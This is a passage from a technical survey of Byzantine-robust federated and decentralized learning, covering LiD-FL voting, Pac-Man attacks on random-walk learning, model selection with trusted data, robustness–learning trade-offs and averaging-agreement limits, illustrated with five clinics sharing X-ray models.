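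candidates, and that no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. Here ε is measured in standard deviations of the honest data. The length doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and before this result nobody knew whether such a list existed.

However, the list grows extremely fast as ε shrinks. If the hidden constant were 1 and a quarter of the data were honest, the list would need about 7 candidates for an error of one standard deviation, about 2,200 for half a standard deviation, and more than 10⁸³ for a tenth, which no clinic could test. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but only for bell curves with the same known spread in every direction.

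### LiD-FL: letting everyone vote

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, brought the idea to federated learning. Their server doesn't try to work out which updates are honest. It keeps a list of q complete models and lets the participants vote on them. Each round has five steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one participant, both at random, and sends the model to the participant.
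2. The participant trains the model on its own data and returns the change. An attacker may return anything.
3. The server applies the change and adds the result to the list, which now holds q + 1 models.
4. The server sends the whole list to all participants. Each honest participant votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data, and attackers vote as they like.
5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

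The required list length follows from counting votes. Suppose there are m participants, k of them honest, and all the honest ones vote for the same model. To push that model into last place or a tie for last, the attackers must give each of the q other models at least k votes. That takes at least qk votes, and they have only m − k. They fail if qk > m − k, which is the same as q + 1 > 1/γ, where γ = k/m. The smallest whole number q that satisfies this is ⌊1/γ⌋.

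With three honest participants out of ten, 1/γ is 3.33, so a list of three is enough. The attackers would need nine votes to give three rivals three votes each, but they have only seven. With a list of two, they would need only six votes to force a tie for the last place on the list.

If the honest participants split their votes between two or more models, at least one of those models stays on the list, because the server drops only one model per round. But it might not be the best one. If the three honest participants each prefer a different model, the seven attackers can easily put the best of the three in last place.

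### What false identities cost

Now suppose the attacker adds 20 false identities to the ten participants. Only three of the 30 are honest, so γ = 0.1 and the list must hold ten models. Nine would be too few, because the attacker could split its 27 votes evenly among nine rival models, tying them with the honest participants' model at three votes each.

A round can improve the best model only if the server picks both that model (probability 1/q) and an honest participant (probability γ). The table shows how false identities affect three honest participants.

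| Hostile identities | Honest share γ | Shortest safe list | Chance of picking the best model and an honest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 3 | 10% |
| 27 | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 97 | 3% | 33 | 0.09% |

Every three false identities add about one model to the list. The time required rises faster, because the chance in the last column falls roughly with the square of γ. Tripling the number of identities makes useful rounds ten times rarer. Honest participants also have to download and test eleven models per round instead of four.

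The server must know a lower bound on γ to choose q. In a network that anyone can join, an attacker can keep adding identities until γ falls below that bound. LiD-FL therefore still requires some control over who joins, even though it doesn't require an honest majority.

### The convergence theorem

Vote counting shows only that some model with honest support stays on the list. Liu and colleagues also proved that the best model on the list improves. Let its excess loss be the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss. If we leave out factors close to 1, their theorem states that after T rounds

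expected excess loss ≤ e^(−μγT/(Lq)) × (excess loss at the start) + q(4ηL + σ²)/(2μγ).

The loss must again be bowl-shaped, with curvature between μ and L. All participants must hold the same amount of data, drawn from the same source. The noise in a training step has variance at most σ², and a participant's estimate of a model's loss is off by at most η.

The first term shrinks with every round, while the second is an error that further training cannot remove. With the 20 false identities added, the first term shrinks ten times more slowly and the permanent error is ten times larger.

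The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δT, where T is the number of training rounds and δ is an upper limit on the chance that voters wrongly drop a clearly best model in any one round. For a fixed number of participants, this guarantee becomes empty if training goes on long enough. In the experiments with 35 participants, 60% of them hostile, the theorem's condition requires δ to be at least about 0.009, even if every honest participant judges perfectly. Over 1,500 rounds, δT is then about 14, so the lower bound on the probability is about −13 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

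Even so, if every honest participant judged perfectly, the vote count alone would keep a clearly best model on the list. The weakness is in the bound for imperfect judges, which is looser than the theorem suggests because the proof drops a square from a standard probability inequality. Suppose 40% of participants are honest, each honest estimate is accurate 99% of the time, and the designer wants at most a 5% risk of failure over 1,500 rounds. The printed formula requires about 95 participants, but the corrected formula requires nearly 700.

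With more false identities, honest participants' loss estimates must also be more reliable. The proof needs a typical honest participant to estimate all q + 1 losses accurately at once. With the shortest list for ten identities, each estimate can be wrong up to about 4.5% of the time. With 30 identities, the limit is about 0.9%. A longer list relaxes this limit but slows training.

### How well LiD-FL works in tests

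Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL on FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). They used six attacks, including random noise, reversed updates and small changes that look like normal variation. The attackers also voted for the worst model on the list. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the six attacks, averaged over five runs, for LiD-FL and for the best of four methods that keep a single model: plain averaging, two kinds of median and an average that limits the size of updates.

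| Task and type of model | Hostile share | List length | LiD-FL | Best single-model method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 40% | 1 | 57% | 24% |
| Characters, logistic regression | 60% | 2 | 55% | 2% |
| Characters, logistic regression | 80% | 5 | 49% | 1% |
| Characters, neural network | 60% | 2 | 71% | 1% |
| Photographs, neural network | 60% | 2 | 50% | 9% |

With ten classes of photographs, random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so 9% accuracy is no better than chance. LiD-FL did well even with neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because their loss isn't convex.

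The single-model methods did better against random noise, which largely cancels out when a server combines many updates. With logistic regression and 60% of participants hostile, plain averaging reached 62% accuracy under this attack, while LiD-FL reached 55%. LiD-FL uses only one participant's update per round, so it loses much of the benefit of collaboration. Lists longer than the minimum gave about the same accuracy, usually with less variation between runs.

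The LiD-FL accuracies are for the best model on the final list. They measure exactly what an existential guarantee covers, but they don't show how bad the other models were or whether every honest participant would have picked the best one.

### A man in the middle could rig the vote

LiD-FL relies on a trustworthy server that counts votes correctly. Attackers may send any update and cast any vote, but Liu and colleagues rule out a man in the middle by assuming that attackers cannot alter other participants' messages or block messages between the server and honest participants.

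Signatures would stop an attacker on the links from changing votes, but not from dropping them. In the example with three honest participants and seven attackers, suppose a man in the middle drops two of the three honest votes. The best model is left with one vote, and the attackers can give each of its three rivals two votes by using six of their seven votes. The server then discards the best model, even though the list was long enough for the number of participants. To keep the guarantee, γ has to be the share of votes and updates that reach the server from honest participants, not the share of participants that are honest.

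### When models travel without a server

Gossip learning has no server to hold a list or count votes, but some serverless systems keep several models in circulation. In random-walk learning, each participant that receives a model trains it on its own data and passes it to a randomly chosen neighbour. Several models, called walks, can travel through the network at the same time. Participants don't merge them, and only those currently holding a walk have to compute anything.

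A hostile participant can attack this design without sending any bad parameters. *Random Walk Learning and the Pac-Man Attack* (Chen, Parag and colleagues, 2025) studies a participant that destroys, with probability ζ, each walk that reaches it. The participant answers network checks normally, and if ζ is below 1 it forwards some walks, so its neighbours have trouble telling it from an honest participant.

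One such attacker eventually destroys every walk, however many there are at the start. In a network of 100 participants where each can send to any other, a walk lands on the attacker about once in 100 steps. If the attacker always destroys it, a single walk lasts about 100 steps on average. With ten walks at the start, learning lasts only about 290 steps on average, so the network must replace lost walks to keep learning.

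### Replacing lost walks

Chen and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, Average Crossing, treats a long gap between visits as a sign that some walks may have died. Each honest participant records when a walk last visited it. If the next walk arrives after a gap longer than a threshold A, the participant sends out, with a set probability, two copies of that walk instead of one.

In simulations with 100 participants, the walks nearly always survived when the threshold A was small and always died out when it was above a critical value. Chen and colleagues proved a similar pattern for a simplified version of the algorithm. Even with a well-chosen threshold, all the walks can still die out. Nobody can then restart the process, because a participant can duplicate a walk only when one arrives. The proof that learning converges therefore applies only to runs in which the walks survive.

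*Self-Creating Random Walks for Decentralized Learning under Pac-Man Attacks* (Chen, Parag and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with an algorithm called Create-If-Late. Each honest participant keeps a copy of the last model that visited it. If no walk has arrived for more than A steps, the participant sends out its copy with probability p at each further step until one does. After the last walk dies, some participant will eventually start a new one.

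The guarantee is that, with probability 1, the walks never all die out permanently. In temporal logic, this is GF(some walk is alive), which means that at every moment, a walk is alive then or will be later. It is weaker than G(some walk is alive), which would rule out any gap with no live walks. In simulations with a threshold of 350 steps, the number of walks fell to zero and later recovered. During a gap, participants still have their stored copies, but nobody improves them. A walk restarted from a participant's stored copy lacks whatever its predecessor learned after leaving that participant.

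For a network of N participants where each can send to any other, Chen and colleagues proved that the long-run share of time spent learning is at least

(N/ζ) / (N/ζ + A − 1 + 1/p).

With N = 100, p = 1 and an attacker that destroys every visitor, this is 91% for a threshold of 10 but 22% for a threshold of 350. A low threshold requires more messages, because participants also start new walks when nothing has gone wrong. But the number of walks cannot grow without limit. With the lowest threshold, A = 1, and p = 1, the average number of walks peaked at about 205 in a network of 100. Setting p to 1/N² kept the average close to one.

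### How far the surviving model drifts

A model whose walk survives has trained on a biased sample of the data. If the attacker destroys every visitor, no surviving model has trained on the attacker's data. The attacker's neighbours also have less influence, because a walk that visits them is more likely to end soon afterwards. Suppose the five clinics form a ring and Elm is the attacker. Birch and Cedar would then each have about a third of the influence on the surviving model, and Ash and Dale, which are next to Elm, would each have less than a fifth.

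Chen and colleagues proved that the surviving models converge to the best model for these skewed weights. Let f be the average loss with the intended weights, x* its optimum and x̃ the model that the walks reach. If every participant's loss is a bowl with curvature between μ and L, then

‖∇f(x̃)‖/L ≤ ‖x̃ − x*‖ ≤ ‖∇f(x̃)‖/μ,

where ∇f(x̃) is the slope of f at x̃. These inequalities hold for any point on such a bowl, so they give a way to estimate the drift after training but don't limit it in advance. A second bound, for training with a fixed step size, is more informative. It contains a term that grows with the square of the difference between the intended weights and the actual ones. When each of 100 participants can send to any other, one attacker that destroys every visitor shifts 1% of the weight and ten shift 10%, which makes this term a hundred times larger.

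In tests on handwritten digits with one attacker among 100 participants, the drift did little harm. When all participants had similar data, accuracy stayed at about 97–98%, the same as without an attack. When their data differed, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the network and the threshold. Missing the attacker's data is a loss if malicious software has taken over a real clinic, because the model then lacks that clinic's X-rays, but not if the attacker is an invented participant with no useful data.

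The proof requires the honest participants to stay connected by paths that avoid the attackers, but they don't have to be a majority. Chen and colleagues explain how to extend the proof from one attacker to several, and their simulations included up to ten attackers among 100 participants. Within these limits, the guarantee is stronger than LiD-FL's, because all surviving walks converge to the same model. Every honest participant that the walks keep visiting should eventually receive a model close to that one.

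Guaranteeing one good model is possible only because the attackers destroy models and never falsify them. Suppose Elm instead replaces a visiting model with a worthless one and sends the replacement to Ash. If no other walk reaches Ash for a while, Create-If-Late, the mechanism that keeps good models alive, would spread the worthless one by making Ash send out its stored copy. Chen and colleagues leave the combination of Pac-Man and Byzantine attacks to future work.

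## Can a participant tell which model is the good one?

A list like LiD-FL's, with one good model on it, helps Elm only if Elm can tell which model that is. The obvious method is to run every model on X-rays whose labels Elm trusts and keep the one with the fewest mistakes.

### How many trusted examples a choice takes

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a bound for this. Suppose a participant has r finished models and m trusted examples that played no part in making them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's accuracy on those examples is within

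ε = √(ln(2r/δ) / (2m))

of its true accuracy. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. The model with the best test score is then at most 2ε worse than the best model on the list, because the test can overrate one by ε and underrate the other by ε. The table gives the number of trusted examples needed for δ = 5%.

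| Models on the list | To choose within 10 points of the best | To choose within 40 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 958 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 75 |
| 33 | 1,438 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 133 |

The last column is enough to identify the good model when the fakes are bad. If one of three models is right 92% of the time and the other two at most 50%, Elm can find the good one with 60 X-rays. But if a fake is right 85% of the time, Elm might not be able to tell it from the good one even with 958 X-rays.

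The number of examples honest participants need grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. If false identities lengthen the list from three models to 33, honest participants need only about 50% more examples.

The examples must be independent of the models, so Elm can't use X-rays it trained on. A participant that votes with the same validation data in every round also gradually loses this independence, because its earlier votes influence which models appear later.

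### A little trusted data and a lot of untrusted data

Charikar and colleagues call this combination semi-verified learning. The learner has a large dataset, of which an unknown share γ is honest, and k verified points known to come from the right source. About log m verified points should be enough to choose among m candidates. A learner without verified points can use the same method to produce a list of candidates, by drawing k points at random from the untrusted data, treating them as verified, and repeating. All k are honest with probability about γᵏ, so about (1/γ)ᵏ attempts should include a good one. With γ = 0.3 and k = 5, the list has about 400 candidates.

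The number of verified points needed doesn't have to depend on the number of parameters. For the long, accurate lists that Chen and colleagues construct for bell-curve data, the number grows with ln(L)/ε², where L is the length of the list. If the constant factors were 1, a quarter of the data were honest and the target error were half a standard deviation, about 31 verified points would be enough. Averaging verified points alone would take about four million for a model with a million parameters. But the method also needs a number of untrusted points that is exponential in L, which is about 2,200 here, so the method is a proof of principle.

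*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies a learner who relies on reviewers, most of whom may be dishonest. Each reviewer judges r random items as good or bad, and the learner knows the truth about a fixed number of items. If honest reviewers make no mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the correct verdicts as long as more than one reviewer in 2ʳ is honest, which is one in 1,024 for r = 10. In the simplest case, the reviews establish only that all the items have the same verdict, so knowing the truth about one item tells the learner whether they are all good or all bad. The method again needs a lot of untrusted data. With 100 items and r = 10, the theorem requires roughly 10²⁰ reviewers.

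### Asking helpers that may lie

A participant with almost no labelled examples could ask others to test the models. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a learner that uses two helpers, at least one of them honest, to choose the better of two models. Without help, the learner needs about 1/η² labelled examples to choose a model within η of the better one, but with the helpers it has to check only one value itself.

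Elm could choose reliably if one of the two helpers is honest, even without knowing which one. It would send both helpers the same unlabelled X-rays, and each would report every model's answers and the correct diagnoses. If the reports agree, they are right, because one helper is honest. If they differ, Elm checks one disputed value and uses the reports of the helper that got it right. However, the honest helper must know the diagnoses, and the clinics' rules forbid Elm from sending out X-rays.

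Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, prove that even one untrusted helper can be enough for a learner to find a good model. If the helper has unlimited computing power, the learner needs only a constant number of labelled examples, however complex the type of yes/no classifier. A dishonest helper can still leave the learner with no model.

### Judging updates while training goes on

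Many protocols judge each update as it arrives instead of waiting for finished models. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), for example, a coordinator uses a fixed validation set to test updates from ten of 50 participants in each round. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that such filtering fundamentally conflicts with learning, because a participant that can judge updates well has little to learn from others.

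They define two games, R-IND for robustness and L-EUF for learning. In R-IND, a challenger gives the participant an update that is either benign or harmful, and the participant must say which, using its own data and whatever else the protocol lets it see. In L-EUF, the participant must use only its own data to produce a model whose loss is within ε of the best model's. The participant's "learning potential" is how much better it would do in L-EUF with everyone's data.

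Their main theorem about tests concerns behaviour-based filters, which measure how an update changes a model's errors. With such a filter, a participant's success in the first game is proportional to its success in the second. The proof relies on the fact that a participant can measure errors only on its own data. If those data are so representative that every possible model's measured loss is within ε of its true loss, the filter works well. But training on the same data would then give a model whose loss is within 2ε of the best, so the participant hardly needs the others. If the others could teach it a lot, its data must miss part of the task, and it can't judge updates that concern that part. For example, if Elm has no X-rays of children, it could learn a lot from a clinic that does, but it can't tell whether that clinic's update is honest.

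The sketch supports a link between the two abilities more clearly than it supports an exact proportion. Raynal and Troncoso also measured the link, using handwritten digits and ten participants, none of them hostile. They gave one participant increasing amounts of data and checked its decisions against the full dataset. With a tenth of the training data, it accepted 31.5% of harmful updates under one filter and 36.9% under another. As its data grew, its decisions improved and its learning potential fell. An attacker that designed updates to pass the filter would presumably succeed more often.

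### Filters that measure distance

The more common kind of filter measures how far an update lies from a reference, such as the participant's own update, rather than testing it. If the distance exceeds a threshold δ, the filter rejects or shrinks the update. Raynal and Troncoso prove that a participant who could set up such a filter to never err could also learn the task alone, by searching the updates within the threshold for good ones and building a model from them, although the search might take impossibly long.

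This theorem covers only perfect filters. It also compares judging a model with learning one from local data alone, but a good reference may come from the other participants. When most of them are honest, the median of their updates can be a reference that Elm could not have found by itself.

An imperfect filter limits the size of each step to δ but doesn't limit its direction, so an attacker can move a model a distance D in about D/δ updates. Lowering δ slows the attacker, but it also slows honest learning. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) examine a related drawback, the effect of robust aggregation on accuracy when nobody attacks, in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*.

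Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance-based filters on handwritten digits with 18 honest participants and two attackers. The attackers tried to set all the parameters of everyone's model to zero by sending updates that cancelled out the honest ones. When participants had different kinds of data, none of the filters let them learn, and their models moved towards the attackers' target. When the data were similar, participants did learn, but their models still drifted.

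Varying the threshold δ of one filter, self-centred clipping, showed the trade-off between learning and resisting attackers. With δ = 0.5, participants learned nothing in 50 rounds, even without an attack. With δ = 5, they learned quickly, but attackers gained almost complete control of the participants' models within 50 rounds. Adapting the threshold to the spread of the updates didn't help, because attackers could nearly triple the spread.

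The same attack on a diabetes task, with two attackers among ten participants, left the models answering "no diabetes" for every patient. Their error rate was only 32%, because most people in the test set didn't have the disease. That equals the best rate in the study whose set-up Raynal and Troncoso copied, so judging by the error rate alone, the filters seemed to have worked.

On a steering task with one attacker among 11 cars, the error settled at about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study. Training for 300 rounds instead of 3,000 may explain some of the gap, but under two of the three filters, the final model always predicted a steering angle of zero. In the version published at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Raynal and Troncoso call both kinds of filter unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as health and driving.

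### Checking a finished model takes less data than training one

The argument about behaviour-based filters assumes data that represent the task for every model training could produce. Elm is choosing among three finished models, so its data have to be accurate for only those three.

Checking a finished model can take far less data than training one. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's bounds, the data needed for training grow with the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. Their bound for testing a finished model doesn't contain d. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) compares the two tasks when some model of the chosen type makes no mistakes. Checking that a proposed model's error is below ε takes about 1/ε² examples, while learning such a model takes at least about d/ε.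 Leaving out constants, with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, checking takes 100 examples and learning takes 100,000. Elm could therefore check a model that it had far too little data to train, so it could be a good judge of finished models and still have much to learn.

Updates are harder to judge because each one changes a model only slightly. By the bound above, measuring one model's accuracy to within half a percentage point takes about 74,000 examples. Comparing two versions on the same X-rays can take fewer, since only the X-rays on which the versions disagree affect the comparison.

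Judging whether a model is close to the best possible is also harder. A model that is wrong 15% of the time may be excellent or poor, depending on what other models could achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of models for which verifying that a model is close to the best takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Elm can therefore check whether a model passes the 80% threshold, but it may be unable to tell whether an attack has kept it from getting a much better one.

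*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) describes a protocol in which each participant chooses among complete models. The participants form a ring in random order, and each sends its model to the next b + 1 participants, where b is the maximum number of attackers, so everyone receives a model from at least one honest participant. Each participant tests the models it has received on its own data, trains the best one further and passes it on. With one attacker among the five clinics, each clinic would choose between two models.

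In tests on photographs, Basil was up to about 16 percentage points more accurate than an earlier serverless defence. Its convergence proof assumes that everyone's data come from the same source and that attackers can't forge identities. When the data differ, a participant's own examples are a poor test of a model, as one would expect from Raynal and Troncoso's argument. To address this, Elkordy and colleagues have participants share some of their data anonymously, 5% in the tests. The clinics couldn't do this with patients' X-rays.

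### Keeping one's own model as a fallback

A cautious participant can train a model on its own data, keep that model out of all merging, and replace it only if a received model does better on held-out examples. By the same bound, the model the participant ends up with is at most 2ε worse than the better of the two, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the participant switches only when the received model scores at least 2ε better, then with the same probability its final model is no worse than the one it trained alone. This stricter rule may reject a model that is up to 4ε better.

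Suppose Ash holds back 500 of its 1,000 X-rays for the test. With two models and δ = 5%, ε is 6.6 points, so a received model must score about 13 points higher than the other. If Elm holds back 100 of its 200, the required margin is about 30 points, and Elm has only 100 X-rays left for training.

This protection doesn't depend on the number of attackers or on secure links, because an attacker's messages can only offer Ash another candidate. It also makes a weak existential guarantee easy to meet. If Ash is honest and can train a model that passes the 80% threshold alone, then with high probability at least one honest participant ends with a good model, whatever anyone else does, even if the other four clinics are all hostile. But the good model then comes from Ash's own training, as it does for the valets that keep the higher score. An existential guarantee is therefore evidence of a protocol's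 usefulness only when no honest participant could have reached the threshold alone.

For Elm, the fallback promises only what 100 X-rays can teach. If that gives a model with 60% accuracy, Elm's guarantee is 60%.

### Harm that the test doesn't reveal

A single accuracy figure can fail to show that a model is dangerous. The models in the diabetes experiment were right 68% of the time, so a clinic whose own model scored 65% on similar patients might replace it with one that never detects diabetes. Measuring errors separately for patients with and without the disease would reveal this failure, but each group would have fewer test examples.

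Rare failures are harder to find. If an attacker's model fails on one X-ray in 1,000, a test on 200 X-rays has an 82% chance of including no such case. Even a huge test set may miss a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a mark the attacker chose, such as a small symbol in the corner of an X-ray, and ordinary test data don't contain the mark. Raynal and Troncoso note that an attacker with too little influence to take over a model may still control a few parameters and insert a backdoor.

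The fallback doesn't protect Elm here. A backdoored model that has learned from all five clinics may be better than Elm's own on ordinary X-rays, so Elm would be right to prefer it based on the test.

### Mixing the local and shared models

A participant can also learn partly from others instead of choosing between its own model and theirs. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, have participant i minimise

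(1 − λ)·Lᵢ + λ·L_C,

where Lᵢ is the loss on its own data and L_C is the average loss of the honest participants. The participant can't compute L_C exactly, because it doesn't know who is honest, so it relies on robust aggregation. With λ = 0 it learns alone, and with λ = 1 it collaborates fully. The part of their error bound that comes from attackers is proportional to λ², so halving λ cuts it to a quarter.

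The best λ depends on how much a participant needs help and how much it can trust the help. For estimating an average, and leaving out a factor close to 1, it is

λ* = v / ((1 + κ)v + h + κΔ²).

Here v is the noise in the participant's own estimate, h is the squared distance between the participant's true value and the honest average, Δ² is the mean of h over all honest participants, and κ measures how far attackers can distort the aggregation. Allouah and colleagues simulated 600 participants with 20 examples each. With their settings, the formula gives a best λ of 0.74 without attackers, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. With 150 attackers, the right mixture had half the error of learning alone.

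According to the theory for classification, a participant should learn alone once the others' data differ too much from its own. The more local examples it has, the smaller the difference it should tolerate. In tests with 20 participants on phishing detection and handwritten digits, full collaboration with robust aggregation fell below 50% accuracy when nine participants were hostile, and learning alone could do better. With three or six hostile participants and little local data, a mixture of the two approaches did best on the digits.

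These tests identify the best λ in hindsight. A real participant would have to train a model for each λ it wanted to try, then choose among them using held-out data. With eleven values from 0 to 1, the bound for finished models requires 305 examples to choose a model within 20 points of the best, but Elm has only 200 X-rays in total.

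## When can every honest participant be guaranteed a good model?

Elm has only 200 X-rays, too few to train a good model alone or to compare many models. To guarantee Elm a good model, a protocol has to send Elm what the other clinics have learned without letting an attacker corrupt that information on the way. The usual approach is to make all honest participants end with nearly the same model, and to limit how far attackers can move that model from the one the honest participants would have reached together without interference.

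### Combining values when one is hostile

Suppose the clinics give each other equal weight and malicious software at Elm sends 9.80. The other four have 0.56, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.40, which average 0.52. The mean of all five values is 2.38, but the median is 0.56. Whatever number Elm sends, the median stays between 0.50 and 0.56. Using the median is a form of robust aggregation. Brave uses another form, the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

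A server would compute one median and send it to everyone. Without a server, each clinic computes its own, and Elm can send 9.80 to Ash and Birch but −9.80 to Cedar and Dale. The table shows what happens if Elm does this in two exchanges and nobody trains in between.

| Rule | Exchange | Ash and Birch | Cedar and Dale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | First | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.060 |
| Median | Second | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.060 |
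| Trimmed mean | First | 0.560 | 0.487 | 0.073 |
| Trimmed mean | Second | 0.536 | 0.511 | 0.024 |

With the trimmed mean, the gap between the honest clinics shrinks to a third in each exchange, but with the median, Elm can keep them apart forever. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, prove a similar failure for models with many parameters. If each participant picks the received updates that lie closest together and takes their geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to those updates), the honest participants may never converge.

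The gap matters because training continues, and an update that Ash computes for its own model may be useless for Dale's if the two models have drifted far apart. This is a particular problem with neural networks, where averaging two good models can produce a bad one.

### Learning together and averaging together

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, turned the two aims, closeness and quality, into a definition. Let θ̄ be the average of the honest participants' final models and L̄ the average of their losses. An algorithm solves C-collaborative learning if, for any small δ the designer chooses,

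- the expected squared distance between the two honest models that are furthest apart is at most δ², and
- the expected value of ‖∇L̄(θ̄)‖² is at most (1 + δ)²C²K².

The slope ∇L̄ is zero where no small change to the parameters would reduce the average loss. K is the largest difference between two honest participants' slopes for the same model, so it measures how much their data differ. C depends on the algorithm, and a smaller C is better.

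The first condition covers every honest participant, while the second concerns only their average loss. A small slope also doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. If the common model is good on the common test X-rays, every honest clinic has a good model as the universal guarantee defines it. The model may still do badly on Elm's patients if they differ from everyone else's.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues then proved that this problem is equivalent to a simpler one, which they call averaging agreement. Each honest participant starts with a list of numbers, and the participants then exchange messages. If the largest distance between any two honest participants' lists is Δ at the start, it must be at most Δ/2ᴺ at the end, for any N the designer chooses. The average of the honest participants' lists may move by at most CΔ, where C is a constant.

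Participants can use averaging agreement to learn. They start from the same model, and in each round they compute their updates, run averaging agreement on the updates, apply the results, and run averaging agreement again on the models to bring them closer together. Conversely, participants can use a learning algorithm to average their lists of numbers. If each participant's loss is the squared distance to its starting list, the model with the lowest average loss is the average of the lists. Any limit on averaging agreement is therefore also a limit on learning.

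Approximate agreement, an older and stricter problem, requires every result to lie within the region spanned by the honest participants' values. This takes more than (d + 2)f participants, where f is the number of attackers and d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, tolerating a single attacker would take more than a million participants. Averaging agreement doesn't require results to lie within that region, and the number of participants it needs doesn't depend on d.

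### Two algorithms and their limits

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for networks in which messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. One of them, minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), needs at least 6f + 1 participants. Each participant discards f of the lists it receives, chosen so that the remaining lists are as close together as possible, and averages the rest. An attacker's list can be included in the average only if it is close to honest values. The search time grows exponentially with the number of lists.

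The other algorithm, RB-TM, needs only 3f + 1 participants. It uses reliable broadcast, in which participants relay what they receive so that an attacker cannot get two honest participants to accept different lists from it. The participants then take a trimmed mean of each parameter. The relaying takes a lot of time. In speed tests on participants with similar data, RB-TM slowed training by a factor of more than ten, compared with at most 1.7 for MDA.

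RB-TM tolerates more attackers than MDA, but its guarantee is weaker. With one attacker among 101 participants, the proofs show that the honest average shifts by at most about 3% of the initial spread under MDA and 40% under RB-TM. No algorithm can guarantee a shift below 2% if messages can be delayed arbitrarily, or below 1% if they arrive on time. For five clinics with one attacker, those lower limits are 50% and 25%.

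### Why one third is the limit

No protocol without signatures can solve averaging agreement if a third or more of the participants may be hostile. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) cites a 1986 paper by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt for this classical limit. The standard proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that some protocol works for three clinics, Ash, Birch and Cedar, when one of them is hostile.

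We can connect two copies of each clinic's machine in a ring, in the order Ash, Birch, Cedar, Ash′, Birch′, Cedar′. The first three start with the value 0 and the other three with 1. All six run the protocol honestly. Each machine has one neighbour with each of the other two names, as it would in a network of three, so it cannot distinguish the ring from that network.

For any two neighbours, a hostile third clinic in a real network of three could simulate the other four machines and send the pair exactly the messages they receive in the ring. The protocol's guarantee must therefore hold for every neighbouring pair.

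| Neighbours | Starting values | What the protocol must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Cedar | 0 and 0 | Both keep 0 |
| Ash′ and Birch′ | 1 and 1 | Both keep 1 |
| Cedar and Ash′ | 0 and 1 | The gap at least halves |

The first two rows leave Cedar with 0 and Ash′ with 1, so the gap in the third row doesn't shrink, and no such protocol can exist. Replacing each clinic with a group of at most f participants extends this result to every network of 3f participants or fewer.

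This proof fails if messages are signed, because the hostile clinic cannot sign for the machines it simulates. But if messages can be arbitrarily late, the same limit holds for a different reason. Suppose Ash starts with 0, Birch starts with 1, and Cedar is hostile. Cedar sends Ash a signed 0 and Birch a signed 1, while the messages between Ash and Birch are delayed. Ash can't wait for Birch, because Birch might be hostile and never answer. Ash has seen only zeros, so it must settle on 0, and Birch must settle on 1 by the same reasoning.

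When messages arrive on time, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' requirements fall to 4f + 1 for MDA and 2f + 1 for RB-TM. The second figure is below the classical limit, so it can hold only if something like signatures forces each attacker to commit publicly to one value.

### The error that remains when data differ

Even a perfect server and unlimited training can't remove every error. Suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dale each report that 0.50 fits their X-rays best, while Elm reports 0.80. If Elm is hostile, the right answer is 0.50. But if Elm is honest and reports 0.80 because it treats many children, and Ash is hostile but reports what an honest clinic would, the right answer is the honest average, 0.575. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer, which will be off by at least 0.0375 in one of them. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) makes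 the general point that Byzantine clients "cannot be distinguished from honest clients with outlying losses".

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how large this error has to be. They describe the difference between honest participants' data with two numbers, G and B, such that for every model

average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L̄‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L̄‖²,

where Lᵢ is participant i's loss. G measures how much the participants disagree at the best common model, where ∇L̄ is zero. B measures how much more they may disagree as the model moves away from it. Earlier theory used only G, but that fails even for fitting a straight line. One participant's slope can grow without limit as the parameter changes while another's stays at zero, so no fixed G is large enough.

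If the average loss is bowl-shaped with curvature of at least μ, then no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below

(G²/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

and if f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), no algorithm can guarantee anything. When each clinic's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value, the formula gives 0.0007 for the example with Elm. That is exactly the loss from missing by 0.0375. The table gives the lower bound for ten participants, in units of G²/8μ.

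| Attackers among ten | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
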